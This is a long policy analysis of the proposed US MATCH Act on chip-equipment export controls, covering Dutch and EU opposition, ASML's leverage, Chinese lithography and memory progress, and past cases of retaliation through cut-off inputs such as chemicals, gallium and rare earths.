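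The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the Dutch would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. An ally that adopted equivalent controls later could get its authority back, but Commerce would have to reimpose American controls if the ally weakened its own.

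The bill's first operative clause is headed "Identifying chokepoints", and a committee version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) refers to "key chokepoint" equipment. The Senate text defines a chokepoint by how well China could replace a tool. It covers a tool unless China or another "country of concern" already makes it both well enough that chipmakers elsewhere would willingly use it and in volumes that would meet 75 percent of demand in the countries of concern. The tool's price and the size of its market are not part of the definition. The bill also lists some tools by name, including every immersion DUV machine.

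The bill would cover any foreign product with American content, or with a chip presumably designed or made using American technology. Because almost every modern machine contains such a chip, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could remove every American part from its product and still be covered. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes this as an expansion of the foreign direct product rule. The bill would also take away most of Commerce's freedom to be lenient with an ally.

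Servicing may matter more than new sales, because Chinese factories already own many DUV machines. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and training. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That would require far more than a tenth of them to fail each year, and Chinese engineers could probably slow the losses by taking parts from broken machines.

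The sponsors also have a commercial motive. Senate Democrats published a statement in which they and their Republican partners complain that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their competitors in allied countries. Each government in a coalition would like the others to bear the cost of an embargo, so the coalition needs some way to discipline its members, at least for tools that more than one country makes.

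### Dutch opposition and the state of the bill

The Dutch government objects mainly to the principle of extraterritorial measures, which a foreign ministry spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners" in November, according to Stanciuc. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the lawmakers risked undermining the technological lead they wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

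ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales this year, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China. Trade minister Sjoerdsma said the Match Act could leave the company unable to do business there. The April Senate text is slightly less strict, because its countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. The investment bank JP Morgan expects a smaller loss and cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill, according to Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*.

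Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both facts come from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays reporting by POLITICO. Germany has its own stake, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, and Zeiss has objected publicly. The EU says it shares the American security aim but has warned Washington against coercive measures, according to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), a dpa-AFX report.

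Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass, but in his reported remarks he didn't specify any countermeasures. One obvious option is the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change a member state's policy. A 150-day deadline for the Dutch to change their export rules seems to fit that description fairly well, but the EU can act only after an investigation and a vote by its members.

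The EU could also add the MATCH Act to its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. It did this with American sanctions on Iran in 2018, and large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued their American business more. ASML would face the same choice, with penalties whichever law it obeyed.

As of 8 December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, which its supporters want to attach to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill on 3 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, has since said that the MATCH Act is too broad and might slip to next year if lawmakers can't amend it in time.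 Sjoerdsma is due in Washington this week to argue against it. A controversy over Nvidia and possible smuggling of AI chips to China has helped the MATCH Act's supporters, so it could still pass later or in a narrower form.

### Whose leverage is ASML?

The American claim rests mainly on parts. ASML owns Cymer, which makes its EUV light sources, but Cymer's factory and engineers are under American law. Rather than stop Cymer's deliveries altogether, Washington could allow them on condition that ASML obeyed American rules on China. The bill explicitly lets Commerce restrict how toolmakers use "essential components". EUV machines bring in about half of ASML's revenue from new systems, so ASML would rather lose its Chinese customers than its light source.

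The claim is weaker for DUV machines, which the bill is mostly about, because Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, also makes light sources for them. Washington would have to rely on other American parts, on the chips inside the machine, or on ASML's need for Cymer in its EUV business.

Access to the American market gives Washington less power over ASML than it might seem. ASML's sales were €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for about €10 billion, leaving about €1.7 billion for the United States and all other countries combined. ASML sold less directly to the United States than to China. But its Taiwanese and Korean customers use American tools and sell to American companies, so Washington can also put pressure on them.

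The Dutch and European reply is that Washington needs ASML as much as ASML needs Cymer. Without new EUV machines, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron could not expand production of advanced chips, and Nvidia could not sell as many AI processors, so a threat to shut ASML down would be hard to believe. Zeiss's optics are as necessary as Cymer's light source, and no American firm could replace either Zeiss or ASML.

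This protects ASML only from extreme threats. Washington can use smaller ones, such as a fine or a delayed licence for a particular part, which would hurt ASML without stopping its production. The Dutch have fewer options of this kind. They could delay EUV machines for American factories, but that would damage their largest company and anger the country they rely on for their defence. The Dutch state has the legal power to intervene in its chip industry, as it did at Nexperia in 2025, but using that power against Washington would do the Netherlands much more harm.

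If Washington and The Hague both claim authority over a Dutch machine, its sale needs permission from both, so the stricter government decides. Washington can therefore easily block a sale to China, and The Hague cannot overrule it. But coercion also requires the ability to allow sales again once the target gives in. If Washington offered Beijing immersion machines in return for a concession, The Hague could still refuse the licence, and a Dutch offer would likewise need American consent. On the record so far, either government can probably deny ASML's machines to China by itself, but both must agree before either can offer them in a bargain.

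### Japan and Taiwan

Japan, like the Netherlands, wrote its own rules. In July 2023 it began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, again without naming China. The MATCH Act would put Japan under the same deadline, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the act's primary targets. IO+ adds Tokyo Electron, the main maker of photoresist tracks.

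Washington's legal claim to Japanese materials is probably weaker. Unlike a lithography machine, a roll of Ajinomoto's insulating film or Nittobo's glass cloth contains no chips. If the maker developed the process itself and uses no important American equipment, the foreign direct product rule does not cover the product. American officials could still ask for an embargo, but they would have to persuade Tokyo, as they had to persuade The Hague in 2019. Home governments may thus have the most control over some of the cheapest inputs in the chain.

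Taiwan is at the other extreme. TSMC uses American tools throughout and earns more than two thirds of its revenue from North American customers. Taiwan's government also depends on the United States for weapons. When BIS told TSMC in November 2024 to stop making certain AI chips for Chinese customers, it stopped. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators asked the US administration to stop foundries such as TSMC, whose factories are in Taiwan, from making AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

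### Does command use up consent?

Critics of this approach say that it erodes cooperation Washington will need later. American officials cannot easily check what leaves ASML's factory or what its engineers do in China, so they need help from Dutch customs officers and security services. A government that resents a rule can enforce it slowly and look less hard for violations. Companies can also buy fewer American parts where they have a choice, which would weaken Washington's hold over them in the long run. Even the MATCH Act's sponsors wrote into its opening that a diplomatic agreement is the "most sustainable path to alignment".

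Supporters can reply that relying on allies' consent alone has left gaps. Allied firms went on selling and servicing tools after American firms had to stop, and the Dutch took over licensing of the two older DUV models only after Washington had begun licensing them. With a fixed deadline, Washington may also never have to carry out its threat. If Dutch ministers believe that American controls will come anyway, they have good reason to adopt their own and keep the licensing in The Hague.

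Dutch behaviour this year partly supports each side. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, while its ministers were lobbying against the bill. According to Darroch, the Dutch government hoped that joining would convince Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. American pressure had not ended Dutch cooperation. But if Congress passes the bill anyway, other allies will see that joining such a pact does not protect them, and Washington will have less to offer the next time it wants their help.

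The critics' argument seems stronger for a long embargo than for a short one. A company can obey an unwelcome order quickly, but replacing American parts or building a European alternative takes years. The embargo on EUV machines has already lasted seven years, and American officials want it to last many more. They will need Dutch officials to keep enforcing it through changes of government in both countries.

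## The case that chokepoints wear out and invite retaliation

Before the export controls, a Chinese foundry such as SMIC had little reason to try a domestic lithography machine because it could buy more reliable ones from ASML. Chinese toolmakers therefore had few customers, and without machines running in real factories they couldn't find out what was wrong with their designs. Once a ban cuts off the better machines, the foundry has to buy the worse one and help its maker fix it, and the maker learns from each batch. The ban reduces sales for the firms of the country that imposes it and protects their future competitors.

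On this view, a state uses up leverage when it imposes a ban, and loses some even when its customers only expect one. A chipmaker that expects to lose a supplier next year has good reason to stockpile parts now, redesign its products around older machines and pay for a second source it does not yet need.

### The last few percent of control

Even a poor substitute can greatly reduce a country's leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that a state that controls 95 percent of the supply of an input leaves its target almost no choice, while at 85 percent the target has real options. In an earlier summary of this research, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues noted that a drop from 95 to 85 percent can sometimes reduce a state's power as much as a drop from 85 to 50.

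Their power formula gives nearly that result. In its simplest version, power is proportional to −ln(1 − w), where w is the share of supply the state controls. If power is 100 at 95 percent control, it is 63 at 85 percent and 23 at 50 percent, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

Russia is their main example. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, it cut the American-led coalition's share of its imported financial services from 94 to 84 percent, and they estimate that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. The simplest version of the formula gives a loss of only about 35 percent, so something else must have changed too, perhaps how much Russia bought abroad. They think this helps explain why the 2022 sanctions had a limited effect. Russia also earned a great deal from oil and gas that year, so it is hard to say how much the preparation mattered.

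The argument fits payment systems better than chip tools. A messaging system that carries a tenth of a country's bank transfers can probably carry half of them once its owners add computers, but a toolmaker that builds a tenth of the machines China needs can't expand that much by next year. The formula leaves out such limits on capacity, so it overstates how much a small Chinese toolmaker would protect China early in a ban.

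### Does restraint pay?

A dominant state may do better to make fewer demands if they drive customers away. Clayton and colleagues reason that countries protect themselves against demands they fear as well as demands they have received. This is expensive because they must replace the best supplier with a worse one. When one country leaves a shared system, the system becomes less useful to the rest, so more of them leave. Even the dominant state ends up poorer, and fewer countries depend on it. If it credibly limits its demands, for instance by submitting to World Trade Organization rules, other countries have less reason to protect themselves and it keeps its customers.

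Part of this carries over to chips. An etching tool works just as well when other buyers leave, so its buyers have no network effects to lose. But toolmakers have economies of scale, and each sale that moves from a Western firm to a Chinese one funds Chinese research instead of Western research. Credibility looks like the bigger obstacle. Washington has widened its chip controls several times since 2020, and the MATCH Act would require officials to widen them again, so a promise of restraint now would probably not persuade Chinese chipmakers to stop testing local tools.

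*The Great Game* (2026), by the same three economists, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, reaches a different answer for a state that faces a rival. In its model, two dominant states sell inputs to each other and finished technology to everyone else. Selling chips to China earns American firms a profit and helps them grow. But Chinese firms use the chips to build AI products, and a third country that can buy those products has less to fear from an American cut-off. If third countries see the two states' products as close substitutes and find the American ones more attractive, Washington can gain more power by withholding the chips than it loses in profit. If the products serve different purposes, it should sell. So the case for restraint in using chokepoints is strongest when the customer has no ambition to become a supplier, which China does have.

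Restraint also preserves little leverage if the rival already plans to replace its suppliers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a Chinese government roadmap of September 2015 aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025. The roadmap came more than two years before Washington banned chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which CSIS treats as the start of the present controls. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters. Dassen has sales to protect, but "speed up" is the right wording, because the controls did not create the Chinese programme. It is still unclear how many years they have taken off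 it.

### What firms told their investors

The most direct evidence that controls change behaviour comes from company documents. Successful threats are hard to study because the target complies and no sanction appears in the records. But managers and analysts discuss these threats, and *Chokepoints* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to find the passages where they do.

They ran the model Llama 3.3 over hundreds of thousands of documents, including transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. A short first prompt flagged about 30,000 documents in which a firm was affected by economic pressure from a government. They then ran a longer prompt on only those documents, which saved a lot of computing. This second prompt had separate versions for export controls, tariffs and financial sanctions, and it extracted how each firm said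 it was responding, sorted into ten kinds of action.

Clayton and colleagues found that firms were much more likely to leave a market under export controls or sanctions than under tariffs. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by increasing research and development at home.

These are self-reports, and a Chinese executive who wants subsidies or a higher share price has reason to announce more research. Huawei, which leads much of the Chinese effort, is not listed and holds no such calls. The language model can also misread a manager who is deliberately vague. And the study can't establish what the same firms would have spent without the controls, because the government had been pushing them to replace imports since 2015. The study is decent evidence that Chinese firms are trying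 harder, but evidence of whether they are succeeding has to come from what they make.

### Processors and memory

By August 2023, about three years after TSMC stopped supplying it, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC. It had replaced TSMC for one product, but in doing so had come to rely more on ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML DUV machines that Chinese firms stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

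According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, China's most advanced node is still 7 nanometres, and without good enough domestic machines it can increase output at that node only by importing more. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and is now at 2 nanometres.

Even so, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, judge that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies this year, which Huawei will package into AI processors. That is an estimate of what the machines can do, and Chinese designers evidently want more capacity than they are getting. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, report that fifteen designers were competing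 for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity in July, and see this shortage as a more immediate constraint than design.

Market shares give a more favourable picture of Chinese chipmaking, partly because the controls keep many of Nvidia's products out of China. The Chinese share would therefore have risen even if Chinese output had stood still. Chinese AI chips passed half of the Chinese market by July, although Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Eric Xu, the head of Huawei, has since said that its Ascend processors outsell Nvidia's in China, but conceded that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei's plans are a better sign of momentum. The company now expects its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first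 quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, another Global Times article.

Each of these processors needs high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2024 Washington restricted foreign firms' sales of it to China. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, had begun making a type called HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. SK hynix started volume production of the same type in March 2024.

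Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT now plans to begin regular production of HBM3E, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output is usable. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), relaying Reuters, puts the figure at just over 20 percent. At those yields, CXMT has to make between three and five units to get one it can sell. No memory maker would choose to do this in an open market, but Chinese buyers are short of memory and can't easily go elsewhere. This is how the embargo is supposed to help a competitor grow. CXMT does have scale. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that it will start about 350,000 wafers of memory a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and only about 25,000 fewer than Micron. Its newer memory also depends on immersion machines.

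Rough trade estimates put Chinese firms' share of all chip equipment bought in China at about a third in 2025, up from a quarter in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese tools for at least half of any new capacity. The overall share is a poor guide to lithography, the segment that matters most. ASML sold China about €8 billion ($9 billion) of new machines in 2025, nearly a fifth of what China spent on chip equipment. If a third of all the equipment was Chinese but almost none of the lithography equipment was, Chinese firms had about two fifths of the market outside lithography.

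### Where the figure of 350 scanners comes from

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, November 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer, reports that an estimated 350 of ASML's advanced machines were operating in China. That figure is probably rounded from a count by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which favours banning all immersion sales to China. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), which relays Tom's Hardware, reports that CTS counted about 343 immersion machines delivered since 2012. Of these, 270 were ASML's NXT:1980i, 22 were the NXT:2050i and six were the NXT:2000i. The other 45 were different types, and some may not be ASML's.

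So the original figure counts deliveries, and it became a count of working machines somewhere along the way. WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the better machines still run. Most probably do, since lithography machines last for decades, but 350 is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate. (A much larger number also circulates. ASML had 1,400 machines in China in 2023, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), but that includes older lithography and measuring equipment.)

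The delivery dates matter more for judging leverage than the total does. CTS estimates that Chinese firms received about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. If so, two thirds of the NXT:1980i machines in China arrived in those two years, after the Netherlands had begun restricting newer models and while it was introducing a licence requirement for this one. Nobody outside ASML can check these figures against its accounts, but they fit other evidence. ASML sells about 130 immersion machines a year, according to Tom's Hardware, so 90 would be around 70 percent of them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China.

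No one could stockpile photoresist on this scale, because it expires within a year or so. The stockpiling also counts against gradual controls, since each partial restriction gave Chinese buyers warning of the next one and time to stock up.

### Home-built machines

*China Faces ‘Critical Chokepoint’ in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) reports that a July 2025 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found China had made little progress in lithography over five years. That may now be changing. Tom's Hardware relays a report by The Information that a Chinese maker, since named as Shanghai Aishengna, aims to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including CXMT.

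Suppose China would otherwise buy as many machines from ASML as it did in 2025. Five Chinese-built machines would then make up about 5 percent of China's supply for the year, and 20 would make up about 18 percent. Going from five to 20 in a year would cut the foreign share from 95 to 82 percent, the range where Clayton and colleagues expect power to decline fastest.

The calculation overstates what the Chinese machines can do, because it treats them as equal to ASML's, and they have not yet proved able to print advanced chips day after day. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from local suppliers have caused delays. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese firm RSLaser has a prototype light source meant for 65- and 90-nanometre tools, generations behind what an immersion machine needs. If ASML's sales stopped in 2027, 20 machines would be less than a quarter of the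 number China bought in 2025, so Chinese factories could keep growing, but slowly.

Chinese EUV machines are further off. TrendForce described a reported Chinese prototype in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed earlier claims that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026.

### Servicing

China could stop needing new machines from ASML long before it stops needing ASML's engineers to maintain the ones it already has. At 20 home-built machines a year, replacing the 343 already delivered would take 17 years. Even at 90 a year it would take nearly four years, and the machines used as replacements would add no capacity.

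Dependence on servicing is greatest for the most advanced chips. When a factory splits one pattern into several exposures, each has to land almost exactly on the last, and two NXT:1980i machines working on the same wafer can align their exposures to within 2.5 nanometres. Worn stages and ageing optics reduce that accuracy. A machine slightly out of adjustment can still print chips for washing machines while it ruins AI processors, so a service ban would probably lower SMIC's yields well before any machine stopped.

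Chinese factories have ways to soften this. They have been upgrading the stages, optics, sensors and controls of older ASML machines through independent engineers and unofficial parts dealers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relays the Financial Times. The memory maker YMTC also kept producing after American toolmakers pulled out their engineers in October 2022. But YMTC had not lost all of its foreign suppliers at once, so the case shows only that a chipmaker can survive a partial withdrawal.

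@lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years in the field, thinks a service ban would backfire. While ASML maintains the machines, it collects operating data that even the factories can't see and uses it to improve its designs. If ASML has to stop, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the maintenance, read the data and copy the machines part by part. @lithos_graphein also argues that continued sales of some immersion machines keep Chinese competitors out, because no factory will redesign its process around a worse tool.

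The point about data is plausible, and people debating the issue in Washington have mostly missed it. The point about copying seems weaker. Chinese firms have had these machines for more than a decade and could have taken one apart at any time, but dismantling a lens does not reveal how Zeiss polished it. A ban would probably hurt Chinese output for some years and then leave China with a better service industry. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much those years matter.

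The MATCH Act would also cost ASML money. JP Morgan's analysts estimate that ASML's earnings per share would likely fall by about 12 percent, and that in the worst case the act could wipe out up to half of what the company earns from servicing immersion machines (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*).

### The gap in computing power

According to a Center for a New American Security report summarised by TrendForce, making advanced chips without EUV lowers yields, slows production and raises costs, but China could still make enough of them to narrow the gap in computing power with the United States. The chips use more electricity, but China is adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. A government that cares more about having the chips than about their cost can tolerate a lot of waste.

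Huawei started far behind Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made that year would supply about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. He expected the figure to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. These forecasts are a year old and predate Huawei's accelerated schedule. If they are even roughly right, Chinese output can grow quickly while the relative gap widens. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often looking at different measures, some at the growth in Chinese output and others at the gap.

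Chinese AI models are much closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. This doesn't show that export controls have failed, because nobody knows where Moonshot would be with unlimited chips. Chinese firms can train on Nvidia chips that they bought earlier or rent abroad, and they can learn from the published methods and outputs of American models. Training one excellent model also takes far less computing than serving it to a billion people. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, at about six months behind, although export controls don't restrict Amazon's access to chips.

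### Retaliation as a deduction

A target that can't quickly replace an input can still retaliate against an embargo, and the expected cost of retaliation reduces the threatening state's leverage. Suppose a threat is worth $490 million before any retaliation. If there is a 50% chance that the target would respond with a ban that costs the threatening state $200 million, the expected cost is $100 million and the threat is worth $390 million. If retaliation were certain and cost $600 million, the threat would have negative value as a bargaining tool, even if the input were irreplaceable.

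Retaliation hurts the retaliator too, so the target's counter-threat must also be credible. How quickly each ban does damage matters as well. Factories use up the minerals that China controls, so a ban on those could pressure the coalition to back down before its own ban on machines had done much damage.

China has been preparing legal tools for retaliation. In April 2026 it issued supply-chain security regulations that, according to CSIS, bring its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one framework. CSIS expects China to use these tools sooner if the United States passes a sweeping law against Chinese chipmakers and their foreign suppliers. It warns that the resulting shortages would slow AI projects in Europe as well as the United States, which gives European governments another reason to resist such a law.

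Retaliation matters less when Washington wants China to have fewer AI chips than when it wants a concession from Beijing. Retaliation can cancel out a threat meant to win a concession. It also makes a policy of denial more painful for the United States, but it does not supply Huawei with chips.

### Measuring the decay

Nobody has yet measured how much faster a chokepoint weakens because a state uses it. One could estimate this by comparing types of tool. If Chinese suppliers gained ground much faster after 2022 in the tools that the coalition restricted than in those it left alone, the controls probably caused the difference. If they gained at similar rates, the 2015 policy explains most of the gains. Governments tend to restrict the tools that are hardest to copy, so a fair test would compare each type with its own trend before the controls. That requires data on Chinese suppliers' market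 share for each type of tool in each year.

In lithography, the best measure of China's progress is how many good wafers a Chinese-built immersion machine prints in a full year of volume production. Deliveries alone could mislead, because a factory may keep a new machine in testing for a long time. If Aishengna's 20 machines for 2027 were running at even half the speed of ASML's by the end of 2028, the immersion chokepoint would have only a few years left. If most of them were still in testing, sceptics of Chinese progress would have been right again. In memory, a rise in the usable share of CXMT's output from a quarter to 60 percent within a year would mean that CXMT had done the hard part. The largest unknown is how long the installed machines would keep running without ASML, and that may stay unknown unless somebody imposes the ban.

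## What happened when cheap inputs were cut off

In July 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Newspapers warned of a worldwide memory shortage, and Samsung's heir, Lee Jae-yong, flew to Tokyo to look for supplies. Yet neither Samsung nor SK hynix reported stopping a production line, and more than three years passed before South Korea gave Japan anything close to what it wanted.

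Cutting off an input can cause alarm, lost output and political concessions, three separate effects that people often treat as one. Alarm here covers what buyers and governments do because they expect a shortage, such as hoarding, bidding up prices and calling emergency meetings. Lost output is what factories fail to make because they lack the input. A concession is a policy change that the coercing state wanted. A government may concede out of alarm before any factory has stopped, or it may bear real losses without conceding.

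### Japan's three chemicals

The chemicals were photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a clear film for folding screens. South Korea bought $144 million of them from Japan in the first five months of 2019, a rate of about $350 million a year. It exported $127 billion of chips in 2018. Japan supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imported photoresist and polyimide, and 44 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride.

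Japan still allowed the sales but began to require a separate licence for each contract, and approval could take up to 90 days. Its stated reason was that South Korea's export controls were weak. But South Korea's Supreme Court had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War, and the Japanese government wanted the South Korean government to settle the matter without making those companies pay.

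Korean chipmakers had perhaps one to three months of stock of these materials. Japanese shipments of hydrogen fluoride stopped in August, but Japan approved its first photoresist licence that month. Samsung could also get EUV photoresist from a plant in Belgium that a Japanese company partly owned. For hydrogen fluoride, Korean factories tried other suppliers, starting with the less demanding production steps. The Korean firm Soulbrain was making a very pure liquid grade by early 2020, and the gas for the finest etching followed some months later. Weak demand for memory in 2019 also helped, because it left the chipmakers with plenty of finished chips in storage.

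Japan's own exporters suffered more lasting damage. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020. Japan kept most of its photoresist sales, partly because photoresist is harder to copy and partly because the Japanese government kept granting licences.

South Korea first responded by complaining to the World Trade Organization and threatening to end an intelligence-sharing pact. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the forced labourers, which was close to what Japan had wanted. Japan lifted its controls on the chemicals the same month. But the controls were costing South Korea very little by then, and Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Japan, so they probably contributed little to his decision.

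### Gallium and germanium

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In 2022 it had exported about 94 tonnes of gallium and 44 tonnes of germanium, together worth less than $100 million. Shipments fell to zero in the first month and then partly recovered as officials granted licences. China banned sales of both metals to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington extended its controls to more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory.

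The US government had a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese supplies of both metals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. That is many times the value of the metal, but only about 0.01 percent of the economy. The actual loss was probably smaller, because trade data suggest that Chinese metal kept reaching American buyers through other countries. The ban did make the metals expensive. Gallium costs about 12 times as much outside China as inside, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on Bloomberg, Reuters and customs data.

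Beijing evidently wanted Washington to stop adding chip controls, though it never formally demanded this. Washington added more in October 2023 and December 2024. China suspended its ban in November 2025 as part of a wider truce, and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in place, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

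### Magnets, cars and the 2025 truce

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes about the same share of the strong magnets that contain them. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule covered exports to every country, so American buyers could not easily get around it by buying elsewhere.

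China's magnet exports had been worth roughly $3 billion a year. In May 2025 their volume was about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Carmakers use the magnets in motors, pumps and speakers and usually keep only a few weeks' supply. Ford shut its Chicago assembly plant for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars for about two weeks, and several European parts makers halted production lines.

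In mid-May the two governments agreed to lower their tariffs, but Washington complained that the licences were still coming too slowly. It retaliated by stopping sales to China of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane. At talks in London in June, China promised to speed up the licences, and in early July Washington let the software companies resume sales. Later that month it agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, which it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip sales were part of the deal over magnets.

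Of all the cases, this one gives the best evidence that a cheap input can change policy on AI chips, even though the input had almost nothing to do with making them. But China's gain was modest. Washington only reversed its own retaliation when it allowed software sales again, and Nvidia had been lobbying hard for permission to sell the H20. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying it. Washington had also imposed the software and H20 restrictions through letters to individual companies, which are easier to withdraw than published rules.

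China went further on 9 October 2025. It added five more elements to its controls and claimed authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent for sales to China. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow supplies for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, advanced memory, and the equipment to produce them. No earlier Chinese mineral control had targeted AI chips so directly.

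Most of these rules never took effect. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China then suspended the October controls for a year, and Washington did the same with a new rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Washington also cut one of its tariffs on China from 20 to 10 percent but kept its ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips. No factory lost output because of the October rules, but car plants had closed that spring, so Washington had good reason to take the threat seriously.

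The truce has continued, but for a shorter period. China extended its pause on the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiates a longer deal, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the similar extension for gallium and germanium showed goodwill. That extension also means both sets of restrictions could return within weeks of each other.

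Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the pause leaves the April 2025 licensing in place. Reuters reported in May 2026 that one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get licences, according to 王. The White House took up the company's case with Beijing. When American officials raised rare earths again on 6 November, the Chinese side turned the conversation to recent American restrictions on China.

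### China's pressure on Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could become involved if China attacked Taiwan. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark. In January 2026 it tightened controls on sales to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June it banned such sales to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 others on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). China says it aims to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

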